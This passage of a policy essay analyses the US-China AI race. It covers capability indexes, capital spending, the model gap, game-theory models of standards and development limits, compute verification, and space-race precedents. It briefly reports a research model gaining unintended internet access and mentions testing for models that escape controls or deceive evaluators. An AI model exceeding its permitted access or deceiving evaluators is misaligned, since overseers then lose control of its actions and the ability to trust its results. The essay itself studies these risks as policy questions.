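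Companies are releasing models faster too. According to Epoch's dates, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model every 86 days on average between May 2025 and February 2026, and every 56 days between February and July 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI and Google released new models within days.

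### Capital spending

According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Their combined total of up to $740 billion is about 80 percent more than the roughly $410 billion Tom's Hardware gives for the same companies in 2025.

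The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) adds Oracle and cites Bloomberg's count of what the five companies have promised to spend in later years. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Companies can't easily cancel such contracts, so spending would probably stay high for some time after the pressure eased. A fall in spending would be good evidence of a slowdown, but high spending is weaker evidence that the race continues.

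### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Analysts can estimate the gap by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on its release on 16 July 2026. The first American model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 on 5 March, so the gap is 4.4 months. This method tends to understate the gap, because GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly better than Kimi K3. Counting from the previous American record, GPT-5.3 Codex's 156.2 on 5 February, overstates it at 5.3 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to draw smooth lines through the scores. A straight line between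 the two American models gives a gap of 4.9 months.

Uncertainty about the score affects the estimated gap more than the choice of method does. Epoch's 90 percent range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a gap of about three to seven months.

Other indexes differ even on the direction of change. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model was 15 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, earlier in the year but only 3 percent behind after a release in September. In late November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. However, it had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the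 gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies make distillation harder.

All of these estimates are based on public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Even with those two months, the lead is probably shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. Some writers think a secure lead would make a deal possible and others think parity would, but the race has reached neither.

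### Government policy

The latest American chip controls, which cover chips rented abroad, may already be slowing Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called for more American open models to compete with China's.

President Trump still refuses to slow the AI race. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Congress may not overrule him soon. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

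Each government also wants the other to move first. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump adviser David Sacks said China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies.

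Trump's fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk cites IFP's estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. If American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the real gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. These are rough estimates, and American companies have recently made distillation harder. If distillation already contributes less to Chinese progress, holding models back would do less to slow China.

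### Signs of easing

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to fix a safety problem after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Even if this second pause had stopped all progress at the frontier, the loss over 11 days would have been less than half a point at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. The episode suggests that a company can pause briefly without falling behind, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index in November.

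Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks is a better sign of slowing, because the company says no incident prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. At Epoch's rate, scores rise about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is less than the margin of error on a single model's score.

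Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, and Garekar says leaders at Google also support a coordinated slowdown. On 30 November OpenAI repeated the call without giving specifics, according to a TechCrunch report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). These statements show that company leaders are worried, but also that the pressure to race remains, since a company that felt free to slow down would not need its rivals to join in.

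Some companies are under financial strain. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. In China, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst told clients that a price war among more than 1,100 language models could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030.

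So far this strain has not reduced the largest American companies' spending plans, and the US government may not let falling share prices slow the industry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, when share prices dropped after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, Trump intervened to have him reinstated.

### Shorter and longer forecasts

In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

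By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect such a system in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main new evidence was the METR report. They calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this speed-up at less than 4 percent. When they adjusted the model to fit METR's estimate, its median date for the automated researcher was February 2027. A simpler method, which extends the trend in how much people say AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028. The dates depend heavily on an estimate whose supporting data Anthropic has mostly withheld.

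Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that 2027 could be dangerous but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much, and he advises readers to also prepare for a mostly normal 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

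The race could continue at the same pace even if full automation takes longer to arrive. If Erdil is right, the United States and China could compete for another 14 years without either reaching it. Forecasts that it will arrive soon are likely to increase the pressure to race now, because a government that believes them will think it has little time to catch up.

### A race with no finish line

The prediction describes what will happen after the race slows, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published by the law and national security website Lawfare, that the race has no finish line. In military AI, each side keeps adding dangerous capabilities, and the other eventually copies them. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or forcing it to submit.

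A lead is also hard to keep because knowledge spreads. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built its first reasoning model, o1, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson don't expect a lasting commercial victory either, since customers can switch between models fairly easily.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. These leads depend on factories and manufacturing experience. AI depends on advanced chips, so its leads may last longer than the o1 example suggests.

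The best argument that the AI race can be won is that the first country to build AI that improves itself might gain a permanent lead. Arbel and Tokson argue in response that progress usually brings diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would let rivals catch up. METR's later findings cast some doubt on this response, although doubling the pace of research at one company is far from a permanent lead.

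If Arbel and Tokson are right, the AI race will have no winner to wait for before starting on standards. Cooperation could still come later, once both governments feel less pressure, which can happen without a winner. But Arbel and Tokson think that belief in the race helps to create it, because each side treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. On their account, governments could start cooperating on safety standards once they stopped thinking of AI as a race, without waiting for technical progress to slow or spending to fall.

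Changing that belief may be difficult. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer. When tests show China behind, people point to its engineers, data or electricity instead, and a government that keeps finding new reasons to worry will not be reassured by a benchmark. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it lacks the advanced chips to turn this electricity into a lead.

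### Less pressure in standards work alone

Pressure could still ease in one area while the race continued in others. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) contrasts the Trump administration's belief that the race can be won with the Biden administration's view that a country could lead it but never finally win. Werbach argues that a country in an endless contest should protect its advantages and deal with the risks both sides face. The U.S. and Chinese governments already assess AI systems, and Werbach thinks they could cooperate on common methods because most of the work would be technical.

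This is plausible for tests of whether a model escapes its controls or gives false results, because neither government wants its own systems to fail this way. It is less plausible for tests of hacking ability. Werbach doubts that either country will give up AI for cyberattacks, and a rival could learn from detailed results which attacks work. Engineers might therefore agree on how to test reliability while their governments kept military tests secret and went on competing for the best models. Such cooperation would be useful, but it would count against the claim that a slowdown has to come first.

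### Thresholds for a real slowdown

The figures at the end of 2026 show that the race is continuing and may be speeding up. Models are improving at least as fast as before, spending has risen sharply, and the US government has tightened its chip controls. Estimates of the gap conflict too much to show a trend. The leading companies have voluntarily paused, but only for a few days or weeks.

No official definition of a slowdown exists, but the following thresholds would be reasonable:

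| Measure | Sign of a real slowdown | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Epoch's best score rises by less than 7 points a year, half the recent rate, and companies on both sides hold finished models for at least 60 days of testing | Progress could stall while both governments kept trying to restart it |
| Capital spending | The four largest American spenders cut their combined total two years running, and Chinese companies do not expand to fill the gap | Public money could replace private investment |
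| US-China gap | One side gains several months on the other, and neither government responds with new controls or subsidies | A new set of tests could change the apparent gap |
| Government policy | Washington loosens chip controls, Beijing lifts some of its own restrictions, and leaders stop citing the race as a reason to avoid safety rules | A trade deal could loosen controls for reasons unrelated to AI |

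The policy threshold should count most because it comes closest to measuring how threatened the governments feel. The changes should also last at least 18 months, to give ISO time to write a standard.

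## Which agreements a slower race would make easier

Even a slowdown that met all of these thresholds would help some agreements more than others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why. It represents how much a government values each result as a number, called a payoff. The examples here use invented payoffs, so the exact thresholds calculated from them mean little, but the examples show whether a slowdown would make each kind of agreement easier or harder.

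### Common standards

In the earlier example based on Krasner's theory, the United States and China each valued a common standard at 3 if it was their own and at 2 if it was the other's, and separate standards at 1. If each government subtracts a fraction *r* of its rival's payoff from its own, the country that would get 2 prefers separate standards when *r* is above one-half. A slowdown that made the governments less hostile would therefore make it easier to agree on a common standard, although they would still argue about whose to use.

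The two countries could also settle two standards at once, for example an American protocol for AI agents and a Chinese format for labelling AI-generated images. Each country would get 3 from one standard and 2 from the other, or 5 in total, compared with 2 if it kept its own standard in both cases. If each government subtracts *r* times its rival's payoff from its own, the package is worth 5 − 5*r* and separate standards are worth 2 − 2*r*, so the package is better whenever *r* is below 1. Even when *r* is 0.7, the package is worth 1.5 to each country and separate standards are worth 0.6.

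The same exchange works for safety tests, which each country can run alone. If separate tests were worth 1.8 each, a package of two common tests would still be worth more, at 5 − 5*r* compared with 3.6 − 3.6*r*. So governments may not need a slowdown to agree on either kind of standard. They would instead need two standards of similar value and negotiators who could trade one for the other, which is awkward at ISO and IEC, where members vote on each draft separately.

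### Relative gains

The fraction *r* measures how much a side cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that countries turn down beneficial deals when a partner would gain more, because the partner may later become an enemy. His own formula penalises only the gap between the two sides' gains, so a package that benefits both equally would incur no penalty.

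Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that countries' concern about a rival gaining more from a deal is strongest between two countries and fades as more take part, because a country that refuses a deal in order to hold back one rival falls behind everyone who accepts it. Robert Powell argued the same year that a rival's larger gain matters when the rival could use it to make war.

Snidal's argument supports agreement on standards. If Europe, India and the Gulf states all accepted a common test and China refused it, Chinese companies would lose sales in all of those markets. The argument gives much less support to limits on frontier models, because only two countries are near the frontier. Powell's argument supports the prediction more directly. A plateau that convinced both governments that AI would not decide a war would lower *r*, even if their companies were still competing for customers, but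 a collapse in investment would not lower it if generals still expected AI to be decisive.

Both sides pay close attention to which country would gain more when they discuss slowing down. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump explained in September 2026 why he would not share more with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Chinese experts in Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) describe the American executives' proposal for slower development as an attempt to contain China and preserve US dominance.

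Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade unless China joins a mutual slowdown. The threat would make refusal more expensive, so it would not depend on the race slowing first. It could also raise *r*, because China would have a new reason to fear American power.

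### Limits on development

An agreement on limits needs enforcement because each country would do best by racing while the other held back. Suppose each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a country that faced the choice only once would race whatever it expected the other to do.

Repeating the choice can change the answer. Suppose the governments choose again every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races for good. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3 every year. A country that breaks it gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year. Let *w* be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

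3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 1/2.

A slower race could reduce what a country gains by racing alone. If that payoff fell from 4 to 3.2, the weight needed would fall to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, and even a short-sighted government would keep the agreement. But a slower race might also be less dangerous, which would make a return to racing a milder punishment. If the payoff for mutual racing also rose from 2 to 2.8, the weight needed would return to one-half.

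| Situation | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff when both race | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast race | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| A lead is worth less | 3.2 | 2 | 0.17 |
| A lead is worth less and racing is safer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.50 |

Supporters of the prediction usually have the second row in mind. A real plateau could easily produce the third.

Hostility makes limits harder too, because a hostile country that races alone also counts its rival's loss as a benefit. With the payoffs in the first row and an *r* of 0.5, the weight needed rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

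All these calculations assume that there will be another year in which to punish a cheat. A prize that ended the contest would destroy this logic. Suppose a country that races alone has a probability *p* of winning for good after the first year, and then gets 4 every year without fear of punishment. The weight needed becomes

*w* ≥ 1 / (2(1 − *p*)).

The minimum weight governments must give next year, relative to this year, is two-thirds when *p* is one-quarter and 1 when *p* is one-half. Since governments give next year at least slightly less weight than this year, no realistic amount of patience would be enough if cheating had an even chance of ending the contest.

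War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the same problem with comparisons to nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and mutually vulnerable. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. Trump described this kind of race when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

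A plateau would therefore help most if it persuaded governments that nobody could win outright. If Arbel and Tokson are right that the race has no finish line, *p* is already low, and limits might be possible while the race continues. But governments act on their own estimate of *p*, so they would have to believe this too.

### Shared danger

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, say that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. For the United States and China, they say, the rewards of cooperating include sharing the commercial benefits of AI and avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating.

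Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each country and racing is worth 3 whatever the other does. A country that holds back alone gets 1. Neither wants to race if it expects the other to hold back, so each needs only enough confidence in the other. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth

4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*.

This is at least 3 when *q* is two-thirds or more.

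If accidents made racing so dangerous that it was worth only 2, a *q* of one-third would be enough. Governments that had been too suspicious to hold back might then hold back, even with the technology advancing as fast as ever. A slowdown could have the opposite effect if it made racing safer. If the value of racing rose to 3.5, each country would need to be five-sixths sure that the other would hold back.

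The two games lead to different policies, and they differ on whether a country would gain by racing alone. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du think it might. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), they describe a prisoner's dilemma among both companies and governments, in which whoever slows down alone may fall behind. They see the same problem in reporting failures. A company that discloses a failure makes everyone safer, but the disclosure hurts the company and may show attackers where to strike.

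Babic and Wong answer that both sides can benefit from AI, since anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. This is true of AI products but not of a military lead, which only one side can have. A better reason to see frontier AI as a stag hunt is that the winner might lose control of what it built. A government that believed this would not want to race even if its rival stopped. Trump does not seem to believe it. Global Times, citing NBC News, reports that he called AI safety concerns a "hoax" in September.

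### A longer future and harder bargaining

The repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests that governments cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), by the political scientist James Fearon, adds an earlier stage in which governments bargain over the terms of the deal. In this model, a longer future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each government more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will apply for longer.

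The longer a standard will last, the more reason a country has to hold out for the one it prefers. Suppose China can accept the American standard now or hold out for a year in the hope that Washington will adopt the Chinese one. Holding out gives China a payoff of 1 that year instead of 2. If Washington then gives way, China gets 1 more in each remaining year than it would have under the American standard. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one-half when the standard will be obsolete in three years, but a chance above one in ten is enough when it will last 11 years.

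If technical progress slowed, standards bodies could keep up with the technology more easily. But standards would also last longer, so both governments would have more reason to hold out for the terms they want, and the bodies' members would be harder to satisfy. The prediction that a slowdown will lead to cooperation is based only on the first effect.

Slower progress would also help by making the balance of power more stable. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause negotiations to break down and even lead to war. A country that is growing stronger cannot easily promise that it won't demand more later, and a country that is growing weaker may prefer to act at once. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) studied how players divide a resource when their bargaining strength changes. Tingley predicted that players would do worse when they were more likely to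 meet again, because a longer future would make the changes in strength matter more, and the experiment supported this prediction.

A plateau would reduce such changes, which would matter most for agreements on limits, because one side's breakthrough could make the other regret having signed. Hard bargaining also does less harm over standards than over limits, since a delay in agreeing on a common test leaves exporters paying for extra evaluations, while a delay in agreeing on limits lets the race continue.

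### What inspectors could check

Trump adviser David Sacks's objection that nobody could verify a Chinese promise to slow down applies mainly to agreements that limit AI development. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reports that in May 2026 Sacks thought the US and China might agree on new cyber standards, since neither wants rogue actors to use AI for dangerous purposes. By September he considered China "very unlikely to join a global agreement" on slowing development. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he tells OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves if they think their models are that dangerous.

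The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that an AI agreement could not be verified, because AI progress gives off no gases that a satellite could detect and foreign inspectors could not check on every company in a huge authoritarian country. It concludes that a deal with China would slow down only the United States.

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips. These are physical objects from a small number of factories, so they should be easier to monitor than a model's abilities, which no satellite can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other if both were determined to make an agreement work.

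| What a country claims | How its rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its AI chips are where it says they are | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras, or the chips report their own location | Smuggling and tampering |
| No data centre is carrying out a large training run | Inspectors check records of each chip's work and repeat some of it | Many small sites can train one model together |
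| The model it submitted for testing is the one it uses | Secure hardware confirms that the two are identical | Existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state |

Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the data centres may be hard to find. Tracking works best when few companies make the chips. The growth of China's chip industry makes it harder, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as records of American exports.

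To rule out a large training run, inspectors could add up how much computing each site had done. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs a million. But five such sites, each with 200,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, could train the model together.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making this harder by restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside world. They could still be used to answer users' questions, which takes little data, but training a model across several groups would be inefficient because the groups would have to exchange much more data. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

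Algorithmic progress is the biggest gap in limits on compute, because researchers can find better training methods without using many chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better methods and data would continue to improve models even under a cap on training compute. A promise to stay under a compute limit is therefore much easier to verify than a promise not to make AI more capable.

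In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most of these methods needed years of research, but engineers had started building some of them by mid-2026. Amodo describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot runs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats computations to check what the chips have been doing. A national inspection system would have to work at a much larger scale. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies build verification tools and would benefit from an agreement that required such tools.

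So Sacks's objection holds for a broad slowdown today, but not for every limit. Some of the obstacles are technical, and engineers can work on those whether or not the race slows. Scher and Thiergart think good verification could itself bring about agreements. The political obstacle is access, which a slowdown might ease.

### Inspections that reveal too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think the problem of how much access to give inspectors is the main reason arms control is so rare. An inspector must see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but not so much that the country becomes less secure. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't reach a deal, even though both would be better off with fewer weapons.

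Better technology does not always solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to monitor, but the information they collect can also give the observer a military advantage. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that, for technologies with both civilian and military uses, this risk grows when the technology is part of many other activities. Inspectors who visit a shipyard to count battleships, for example, may learn about every other vessel there. AI data centres have this problem in an extreme form, since the same building may hold a company's model weights, its customers' data and work for the military.

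A slowdown could make limits easier to agree on by reducing the gain from cheating. Suppose a country that secretly races gets a payoff of 4 if it isn't caught and 2 if it is, because its rival then races too. If keeping the agreement is worth 3, the country will keep it only if inspectors have at least an even chance of catching it. If racing undetected were worth 3.2 instead of 4, a one-in-six chance would be enough. Governments could then accept lighter inspections, which reveal less. This is one of the better arguments for the prediction, but it depends on racing becoming less tempting, not just slower.

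China would have to change its rules to allow much of this access. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms. The latest safety framework from TC260, the Chinese standards committee, lists some dangers that also worry American researchers, including models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves. But the framework is guidance, and no Chinese rule or American law gives independent evaluators continuing access while a company trains a model.

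Standards for testing models require less access to them. A laboratory can measure how a released model behaves without seeing its weights, and a government that doubts a foreign result can repeat the test itself, but neither can do this with a secret model.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

An agreement that both sides can verify at first may later become unverifiable. Economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause agreed between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to discover the breach and restart its own work.

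But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in the model their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more compute, so it catches up faster. After 24 months the leader has less than six months to respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

An agreement to pause stops being worthwhile when the time to respond is so short that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. Neither country gains by cheating if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the chance that high costs more because inspectors must work faster. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

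| Month of the pause | Time the leader has to respond | Monitoring cost to each country | Is the agreement still worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile just before month 19, or before month 11 if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach.

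These results qualify the argument that evenly matched rivals are the most likely to agree. Goldstein and Salib explain why equals would want a truce, but in Gan's model equals find it harder to keep one. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost per unit of monitoring, the two countries could not start an agreement, but halving that cost would make one possible.

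How long cooperation could last also depends on why the race slowed. If companies continued to build data centres during a technical plateau, compute would keep growing and the time for cooperation would still run out. When Gan assumes that compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts only until about month 11. Slower growth should therefore make it last longer, so a fall in investment, or an agreement that also limited new chips, could help a pause more than a technical plateau would. Cooperation could also last longer if both countries promised to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In the main example, this extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

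Greater danger can make a pause harder to enforce. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a leader that discovered cheating might prefer to keep waiting. The other side would know this, so the threat to restart the race would not deter it. When Gan assumes an 80 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, the agreement cannot hold at the start. It becomes possible after about six months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and lasts until about month 10.

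Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, so it understates those costs. It is more reliable on the general point that, if compute grows during a pause, inspectors who are fast enough at the start may be too slow two years later.

One response is to decide in advance how the agreement will end. Finke looked at eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets out criteria for ending the treaty entirely. For AI, Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. A fixed period would also allow the parties to renegotiate before it expired. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier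 data centre so far took to build. The notice period would help only against countries that leave openly.

### Measures each side would want anyway

Some measures need neither a slowdown nor inspections, because each side benefits from them whatever the other does. The Australian Institute of International Affairs gives the examples of human control over lethal force and direct communication in a crisis. It argues that a military whose AI escalates a conflict without permission endangers itself first. A direct line between governments would help both avoid a war that neither chose.

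Suppose a country values keeping such a measure at 3 if its rival also keeps it and at 2 if its rival drops it. It values dropping the measure at 2 if its rival keeps it and at 1 if its rival drops it too. Keeping the measure is better whatever the rival does, so neither country has to trust the other.

The incident channel comes close to this. The University of Technology Sydney article argues that the United States would benefit from containing AI-driven cyberattacks before they spread through shared software and supply chains, even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. China has the same interest. The two governments agreed to set up the channel at a September 2026 summit where, according to CBS News, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Reporting incidents honestly is harder because it may reveal a weakness, but a channel that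 governments use selectively can still prevent some misunderstandings.

Human control over weapons is a less certain case. If an automated weapon reacts faster than one that waits for approval, a military might get 4 by removing the human while its rival keeps one, instead of the 3 it gets when both keep control. The rival might then get 0 instead of 2, and would do better to remove the human too and get 1. These payoffs would make the choice a prisoner's dilemma again, and outsiders would find it very difficult to check whether a person had really approved a strike. Militaries would keep humans in control without outside enforcement only as long as commanders fear losing control more than being slow.

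The institute hopes that keeping such measures will build trust from which deeper cooperation can grow. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives a reason for doubt. Max predicts that engineers and companies may make progress on technical standards and safety while governments continue to compete in secret over military AI. The prediction draws on research into the European Union and Russia, which continued to cooperate on trade and energy for a time through a serious security crisis, though this did little to improve relations between the governments.

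## What followed the space and nuclear races

Game theory can show why a slower race might help or hinder an agreement, but not which effect is stronger in practice. The best historical evidence comes from the United States and the Soviet Union, which negotiated throughout their space and nuclear races. If races give way to cooperation once they slow, most of the two countries' lasting agreements should date from after the competition eased.

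The pressure in the space race eased after American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. In the nuclear race, it eased during the 1970s, in a period of better relations known as détente, and again from 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow.

### Space cooperation before the Moon landing

The space race began inside a cooperative project. During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, about 60,000 scientists from 67 countries studied the Earth together and shared their data. The Soviet Union joined in 1955, after the organisers decided to include satellites, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, as part of the project. Cross (2022) argues in *International Cooperation during the Space Race* that historians have neglected this cooperation. But Sputnik also showed that Soviet rockets could reach the United States, and Congress created NASA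 within a year.

The American and Soviet space programmes reached their first formal agreement in June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis. In March, President Kennedy had sent the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a list of possible joint projects. Khrushchev welcomed most of them but would not cooperate on crewed exploration without progress on disarmament. On 8 June, Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoli Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed on three projects: sharing weather data from satellites, mapping the Earth's magnetic field and testing communications by satellite. Work on the projects continued after the crisis, although Cross acknowledges that some results fell short of the plans.

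Both governments had competitive reasons to cooperate. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, saw a "real political advantage" in appearing keen to work with the Soviets.

In September 1963 Kennedy went further and proposed a joint expedition to the Moon. The House of Representatives voted to prohibit spending on joint ventures with the Russians, and Soviet officials called the offer too vague. The Soviet Union also had little to gain, because most people still thought it was ahead in space and a joint programme would have made the Americans look like equals.

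The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while both were still preparing to send people to the Moon. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and territorial claims in space, and it remains in force. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives three reasons why the weapons ban was easy to accept: neither side thought such weapons would be much use, each could see what the other put into orbit, and the treaty did not stop anyone from developing them.

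They also argue that a country unsure of winning a race will prefer rules that protect the loser. The 1967 ban on territorial claims in space fits this argument well, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew then which of them would reach the Moon first.

### Apollo-Soyuz

NASA's budget had started to shrink in 1967, and the Moon landing left the agency without a main goal. Soviet space officials were also finding it harder to get money. Cooperation offered both sides a way to share costs and regain public attention.

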